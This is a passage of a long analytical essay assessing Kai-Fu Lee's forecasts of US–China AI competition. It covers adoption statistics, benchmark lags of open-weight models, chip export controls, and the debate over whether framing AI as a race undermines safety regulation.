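Most of these figures are old, and some measure wealth as much as diffusion. A country with hundreds of millions of poorer people will score badly on an index of access even if its coastal factories are very modern. Ding also notes that slow adoption is not unique to China. In an April 2024 survey, only 7% of Americans said they used ChatGPT every day.

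China's official internet registry counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population and about twice as many as six months earlier. In a Pew survey from the same year, 34% of American adults said they had ever used ChatGPT. Use is defined differently in the two counts, but they don't suggest that Chinese consumers are slow to adopt AI. They fit Lee's September 2024 prediction that AI apps would soon spread quickly in China.

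Ding's claim, however, is about firms, and Lee himself may have provided the best evidence for it. At a conference in October 2025, VentureBeat reports, he said that the United States would clearly lead in enterprise adoption because Chinese companies had not developed "a habit of paying for software on a subscription". American firms that sell AI tools to businesses can spend the revenue on more research. Lee did not expect China to find a substitute for subscriptions soon.

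Lee and Ding disagree less than they seem to. Lee built his case on consumer apps, where China is fast, and had always rated it far behind in business AI. Ding thinks the rest of the economy matters more. If the goal is productivity, Ding is probably right to focus there, but electricity took decades to spread, and 2026 is too early to settle the question for AI.

### DeepSeek and the size of the gap

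In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 was open-weight, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. The company said it had used less advanced chips and spent less than its Western rivals. Two months later, Lee told Reuters that China had gone from six to nine months behind in everything to about three months behind in some core technologies (*DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). He thought it was ahead in a few areas, such as the software engineering that makes computing infrastructure run well.

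Estimates of this gap now come from several directions, and they don't agree. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a benchmark index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and defines the lag like this:

lag at release = (day the weights became public) − (first day a publicly available closed model had matched the score)

R1 was 130 days behind by this measure, so Lee's figure of three months was a little low. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 its lag had grown to 93 days, about three months, because no better open-weight model had appeared in the meantime.

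In cybersecurity the gap is wider. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model on his index performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. His figure differs from Raschka's partly because Kimi's weights were not yet public and Barry's top model was GLM-5.3, from another Chinese company, Z.ai. But open-weight models also seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability, where the research group Epoch AI, which published Barry's analysis, puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. They are catching up in hacking, though. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, measured a lag of four to seven months for two recent Chinese models, down from six to ten through most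 of 2025.

These figures only approximate the gap between China and the United States, because they compare models that anyone can download, the best of which are Chinese, with models that companies keep closed, the best of which are American. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind in December, so China leads among open-weight models by about three months. Laboratories in both countries may also have stronger unreleased models.

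A lag measured in days also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. A Chinese laboratory can come very close to the lead and then lose much of that ground within a week. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, Simon Willison noted that Artificial Analysis scored it above every rival but one on its main index. Five days after the weights came out, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which by December scored 368 on Raschka's index to Kimi's 337.

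Lee's own estimates have become more cautious than the benchmark results. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg that Chinese open-weight models offered the best performance of six months earlier at a third of the price, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language account, *李开复：中国AI将赢得全球覆盖战，靠开源和极致效率* (2026). By November, in an interview reported in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (2026), he put the gap at six to twelve months and described the United States as "way ahead" on breakthroughs. He now expects China to win on reach. He compares OpenAI and Anthropic to Apple, with the best and most expensive product, and expects Chinese companies to supply the equivalent of Android phones, nearly as good and much cheaper, to everyone else.

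### Scoring the four waves

Lee gave a date for his ratios, but nobody has defined what a 60–40 balance in internet AI would look like, so only the direction of each forecast can be checked against events.

| Wave | Forecast for 2023 | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | China ahead | ByteDance excelled at recommendations; American firms led in chatbots | Too early |
| Business AI | US well ahead, by a smaller margin | US still well ahead in 2025 | Right about the leader, no clear sign of narrowing |
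| Perception AI | China far ahead | China used face and speech recognition more widely | Probably right about use |
| Autonomous AI | Level | China far ahead in robot numbers; US slightly ahead in robotaxis in 2025 | About right for vehicles, too low for robots |

Internet AI should have been the easiest of Lee's forecasts to get right. TikTok became the world's most downloaded app because of its recommendations, and Western companies copied it. Yet in October 2025, two years after his deadline, Lee still described a Chinese lead in consumer AI as "likely to happen". He made a new forecast, which may well prove right, that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would move faster than Meta and YouTube because he thought they were better at working out what users want.

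At the same conference, he said that China had used perception AI, such as computer vision, speech recognition and translation, more widely than the United States. The police contracts that Beraja and colleagues studied are one reason. His claim of wider use is weaker than the fourfold lead he had forecast. Language models now also interpret images and speech, which makes this wave harder to separate from the others.

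China's largest numerical lead is in robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024 and about 34,000 in the United States. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, reports a Stanford study that found China still ahead in installations. This ratio of nearly nine to one does not measure the countries' relative strength in AI. China was already the largest buyer of industrial robots when Lee wrote his book, and he acknowledged in Caixin that the intelligence of the robots in its factories was "still rather low". Lee's better evidence is Unitree, a Chinese company that sells humanoid and four-legged robots for a fraction of American prices. He credits cheap manufacturing, fast suppliers and investors who, unlike American ones, like to fund hardware.

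The two countries are closer in robotaxis. Waymo, Google's sister company, reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, and Baidu's service reached the same number of weekly driverless rides that October. A gap of about six months makes them roughly level. Lee's numerical forecast has held up better here than his reasoning, since he had expected American caution about road tests to hold the technology back.

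The larger problem with the scheme is that general-purpose language models don't fit into any one wave, since they answer consumers' questions, write companies' software and can control robots. A forecaster could have got all four ratios right and still missed the most important development.

### Whether data was the reason

China did not catch up by 2023. By late 2026 it was within months of the United States in language models and ahead in making robots, but still behind in business software, compute and new ideas. A supporter of Lee could fairly say his forecast came partly true a few years late, though whether it did so for the reasons he gave is still an open question.

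The best support for Lee is how Chinese laboratories caught up. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, describes Kimi K3, released in July 2026, as a case of a Chinese laboratory "executing on scaling the known areas", with far fewer resources than its American rivals. Those areas include data, algorithms and the practice environments in which models learn. This closely resembles Lee's age of implementation. But the laboratory gathers or generates this data, which consists of text and practice problems, and doesn't need a population of shoppers to do so. R1 learned to reason largely by attempting mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. Sheehan had suggested in 2019 that such methods would make human data less valuable.

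Talent probably matters more than user data. The Wire China reports that China's share of the world's top AI researchers rose from 29% in 2019 to 47%. The count is based on where researchers earned their first degree, so it includes many who work in California, but the pool that Chinese companies can hire from has clearly grown. Chinese researchers could also use key methods that American companies had published, and some Chinese firms built on Meta's open-weight Llama models. In October 2025 Lee said that the ten highest-rated open models were all Chinese, so American companies can now build on Chinese work too.

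American companies have accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This is much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models, and a year later Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company of it. Distillation would help explain why Chinese models stay so close behind American ones and why they have trouble overtaking them. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the catching up it accounts for.

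American chip restrictions have both hindered and helped Chinese AI companies. Lee called the sanctions a "double edged sword" in 2025, and he has since guessed that DeepSeek has 1% to 3% of the computing power of its American competitors. The chip shortage gave engineers a strong reason to economize. Lee now says it was not the main reason, because Chinese companies are frugal anyway, though in the same interview he said the restrictions had shaped their strategy. Cheap training is useful to a follower, but it is less clear that it is enough for a leader. Lee accepts that American companies have good reason to spend more, since researchers need compute for experiments.

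State support is the hardest factor to weigh. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that investors with government ties took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025. Lee's own venture firm has taken money from government bodies, but DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund. Lee denies that Beijing organized the turn to open-weight models and credits competition among companies seeking profit. In the Bloomberg interview, as reported by 凤凰网, he attributes China's progress to thrifty engineering, fierce competition and low prices, and does not mention a data advantage.

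## The book and the argument over an AI race, 2017 to 2026

Americans were worrying about a Chinese lead in AI before Lee's book came out. In 2017 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. China's national AI plan sets goals for the same three years, so Schmidt in effect forecast that the plan would succeed. Neither of his first two predictions came true on time. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, thought China's progress should give Americans a "Sputnik moment" of their own.

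Zwetsloot and colleagues found that "AI arms race" had fewer than 300 Google results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by November 2018. The phrase was clearly spreading before the book came out, although search results are a crude measure and the second count, taken two months after publication, includes some of the book's publicity.

By 2018, companies were also using the idea of a race to argue for public money and against regulation. Transformer's 2026 history, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, cites a New Yorker report about Sam Altman of OpenAI. In 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep pace. One official later decided that this was just a sales pitch.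 In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the country behind China.

### Lee's warning and the reviewers' reply

Lee opposed an AI arms race. In his final chapter, "Our Global AI Story", he warns that talk of one encourages zero-sum thinking and could keep both countries from gains they might share. He compares international competition in AI to the early export of steam engines and lightbulbs, which made money for the sellers and were useful to the buyers.

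A week after publication, Lee explained his reasoning to the president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He said Chinese investors were funding Chinese companies to make products for Chinese people, while American companies served the developed countries. Because "the two don't collide", he said, growth on one side would not shrink the other. He added that America was stronger in research and China in implementation, so each could learn from the other.

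Zwetsloot and colleagues agreed with Lee's warning but called it "too little, too late" given the book's title and tone. They thought that exaggerating China's strength would make the debate more zero-sum, whatever Lee intended. They feared that a return to Cold War thinking could lead governments to deploy accident-prone weapons too early or spread dangerous technology by mistake.

The press coverage supports them. Fortune (2018) wrote that the two superpowers would force smaller countries into "rival techno-blocs", and the Council on Foreign Relations used "Artificial Intelligence Race" in the title of Lee's lecture. Lee did not write the headlines, but his own numbers lend themselves to them. Before the last chapter, he scores the two countries on each of his four waves, and their shares always add up to 100, so China cannot gain a point without the United States losing one.

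Lee's argument about separate markets has also held up badly, since he now expects Chinese companies to supply most of the world with cheap models, in direct competition with OpenAI and Anthropic. Competition for customers is still very different from an arms race, because the customers benefit. The reviewers wrote so soon after publication that they could only predict that the book would encourage arms-race thinking. Whether it did depends on who used the book and for what.

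### Who used the book

Some of the book's best-known readers were not mainly interested in the race. When Politico asked Senator Mark Warner for the best book he had read all year, he named Lee's book and talked about economic upheaval. Justice Anthony Kennedy recommended it to a Judicature contributor, whose *I Recommend* praised its moral vision as well as its account of "China's relentless drive to dominate the field". These recommendations show that the book reached powerful people, but they show little about its effect on policy.

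Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who studies how rising and ruling powers come to fight wars, published *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* in The National Interest in late 2019. He calls Lee's book an "insightful summary" of China's engagement with AI and mentions that Lee had guided him around Beijing's technology district. Much of the essay follows Lee closely. It repeats his description of China as the Saudi Arabia of data, with "hungry entrepreneurs" and an advantage in any "era of implementation". It also keeps Lee's main reservation, that new breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning would favor the United States.

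Allison wrote the essay with a technology leader who asked to remain anonymous. A 2020 version, the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, lists Schmidt as co-author. Lee had avoided the subject of AI in warfare, telling the Council on Foreign Relations that anything he said about it would be "purely speculation" because his firm stayed away from weapons. Allison and Schmidt use Lee's material in an argument that also covers air combat, drone swarms and the Communist Party's hold on power, and they conclude that this is a race the United States "can and must win". They also ask whether Washington and Beijing should explore limits together, as American officials briefly considered doing with the Soviet Union over the atomic bomb in 1945.

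This is the best evidence that the reviewers' fear was justified. But Schmidt had been predicting Chinese dominance since 2017, so he did not get that conclusion from Lee. The book gave him and Allison examples, a slogan and the authority of an insider.

The book's other possible influences are unproven. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, quote the presidential candidate Andrew Yang, who said in a televised debate that America was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China" and pointed to China's data and research spending. This resembles Lee's argument, but Qi Lu had made the same argument about data before him, and Pascal and Hwang do not connect Yang with the book. They also discuss the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it, but do not mention Lee. Schmidt chaired the commission and Work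 was its vice chair, and both had issued warnings before the book appeared. Allison wrote that he hoped to help the commission, so he could have brought Lee's ideas into its work, but this does not show that he did. Transformer's history of the race narrative never mentions Lee.

In a 2022 essay for Foreign Affairs, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace challenged Lee's claim about data. They argued that a dictator who relies on AI trained in a censored society may just get his own illusions back, in which case more data is not much of an advantage.

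### From data to chips

In their 2020 version, Allison and Schmidt wrote that in AI "brain power matters more than computing power". American policy soon rested on nearly the opposite view. In 2021 Schmidt's commission recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, and the Biden administration imposed its controls in October 2022. According to Transformer, some of the thinking behind this policy came from people who expected AGI and believed the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. After ChatGPT came out, more officials took that possibility seriously.

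Governments can also restrict access to compute. The United States can forbid companies to sell chips to China, but it can do nothing about how many people there order lunch on their phones. Lee's argument gave Washington a reason to worry but few ways to act against China.

Two writers made the new case with particular force. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. He then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, data centers and energy companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that DeepSeek's success made chip controls more important.

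The strongest version of their case is that AI may soon do most of the work of scientists, engineers and hackers, and that a country that gets such systems before its rival could gain a huge military advantage. Because these systems can also help design their successors, a short lead might become a lasting one. They need enormous numbers of chips, which America and its allies largely control, so withholding chips would take little sacrifice and keep an authoritarian government from getting such systems first. The argument does not depend on Beijing racing today, because Beijing could change its priorities faster than the United States could rebuild a lost lead. Aschenbrenner adds that a country can slow down to make its systems safe only if it is well ahead, and that a two-month lead is too short.

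The crux is how fast AI improves once it helps to improve itself. Suppose ability doubles every *D* months in both countries and China is *L* months behind. The American advantage is then

ratio of abilities = 2^(*L*/*D*)

A three-month lead puts the United States ahead by about 19% if ability doubles every year, and eightfold if it doubles every month. Nobody can really measure ability in doublings, but the formula shows why the same three months look trivial to some people and decisive to others.

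In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt that growth will be so fast. They argue that returns usually diminish, since each further improvement in a model has taken a large multiple of the previous compute, and that self-improving AI would run short of hardware and electricity. Their prediction is reasonable, but trends from a period when people did most of the research are weak evidence about what happens when AI does it.

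The Trump administration kept the idea of an AI race but changed the definition of winning. Its July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*, aims for global dominance by spreading American AI as widely as possible. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant a world that runs on American technology. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China for a 25% fee. Fortune (2026) contrasts this decision with Amodei's view that export controls are essential.

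### Whether safety rules would let China win

Opponents of AI regulation have cited the race more and more openly in their arguments. In May 2023 Altman warned the Senate that rules could slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress". In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests before companies released powerful models, would let China take the lead. More recently, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals do not quite match what people want.

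In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) replied that the United States had plenty of time to regulate. Chinese researchers told them that China's language models were at least two or three years behind. Of the models whose chips they could identify, 17 used Nvidia chips and three used Chinese ones. When Baidu launched Ernie Bot, its rival to ChatGPT, it showed only recorded examples. Chinese developers also faced stricter rules than American ones. One chief executive joked that Chinese models could not count to ten, because eight and nine might suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

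Their summary was that China trailed by "years, not months". By late 2026 the gap in general ability was about three months. How much of their argument is left? Suppose the American lead is *L* months and a rule delays American models by *d* months. Some share *s* of that delay also reaches China, because its laboratories learn from American ones. Then

remaining lead = *L* − *d* × (1 − *s*)

A six-month delay leaves at least 18 months of a two-year lead, whatever *s* is. The same delay eliminates a three-month lead unless *s* is more than one half.

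Toner, Xiao and Ding expected the share *s* to be high, and compared Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was released in September 2024 without an explanation of how it worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had R1 ready four months later. Chinese laboratories have since developed methods of their own, so *s* is probably well below one, but nobody has measured it.

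The reply therefore still holds for modest rules. A month of safety tests would leave the United States two months of its current lead even if China did not slow down, and companies can continue their research while the tests run. The reply no longer holds for a long pause by the United States alone. It is still right that China regulates AI. Chinese companies need permission to launch a model, although Schmidt said in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". American companies faced no comparable national rule at the time.

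Several objections to racing hold even if China is not far behind. Arbel and Tokson mainly worry that racing makes AI less safe, because hurried developers spend less time on testing and safeguards. They also warn that nobody yet knows how to reliably align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with human goals. If they are right, the winner is in danger from its own system, almost regardless of the size of its lead. Scharre (2021) makes a related point about weapons in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. He denies that there is an arms race in AI but thinks that belief in one could lead militaries to skimp on testing.

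A bigger American lead could even increase the danger of war. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* considers what China might do if it expected an American superintelligence to disable the Chinese nuclear deterrent. China's leaders could accept permanent subordination, or they could attack data centers and chip factories before that happened, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes. This objection is strongest if AI becomes as powerful as the defenders of racing expect.

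Arbel and Tokson's best-known objection is that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. For Aschenbrenner and Amodei, the finish line is the point at which AI can improve itself fast enough to make a lead permanent, so anyone who rejects the race metaphor still has to argue that such a point is unlikely.

### Different contests and different goals

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, makes a more limited criticism in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). He thinks the competition is splitting into several contests over the best models, computing infrastructure, which country's technology the world adopts, and AI in robots, vehicles and factories. An advantage in one does not automatically carry over to another. He expects the United States to lead in some and China in others, which he calls an asymmetric form of bipolarity.

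Kahl is not against competing, and he worries that selling H200 chips will help China spread its cheaper technology. Six months earlier, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he and Mitre had counted five races and recommended strict export controls. The fifth was a "race to the bottom" on safety, which they wanted both countries to avoid by sharing information about AI accidents. Counting several races fits the past few years better than a single score does, since China uses far more robots and the United States has far more compute. But the races are not fully separate, because compute helps with nearly all of them. If a very capable model could design better robots, the leader in models might soon lead in other races too.

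In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the technology analyst Kyle Chan argues that American laboratories are racing one another to AGI, while the Chinese government wants AI in factories, hospitals and public services. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, and that the government has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would need. China's economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, much as Lee did.

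This is good evidence against the idea of a Chinese Manhattan Project. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba say they want AGI and China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring ways to develop it. David Edelman, a former White House official who took part in the same discussion, partly disagrees with Chan. He thinks a race shapes Chinese politics, whereas American officials tend to invoke one to justify what they already wanted to do.

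*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) collects essays on how the metaphor affects the people who use it. Verity Harding, formerly head of policy at DeepMind, argues that leaders who think they are in a life-or-death race will refuse to slow down or help anyone else, and so create the conflict they feared. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the economist Diane Coyle objects that the metaphor makes the interest of middle powers such as Britain in AI look like a matter of choosing a side.

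Harding's claim is plausible but hard to test, since governments have other reasons to compete. Transformer reports one anecdote that supports it. When the White House published its plan in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. The plan cites the space race as something America won, but Harding would rather use it as a model because diplomacy eventually turned that rivalry into a set of rules.

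The historian Niall Ferguson accepts the word "race". In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement. Cold War governments had no doubt they were in an arms race, but they still negotiated limits on it.
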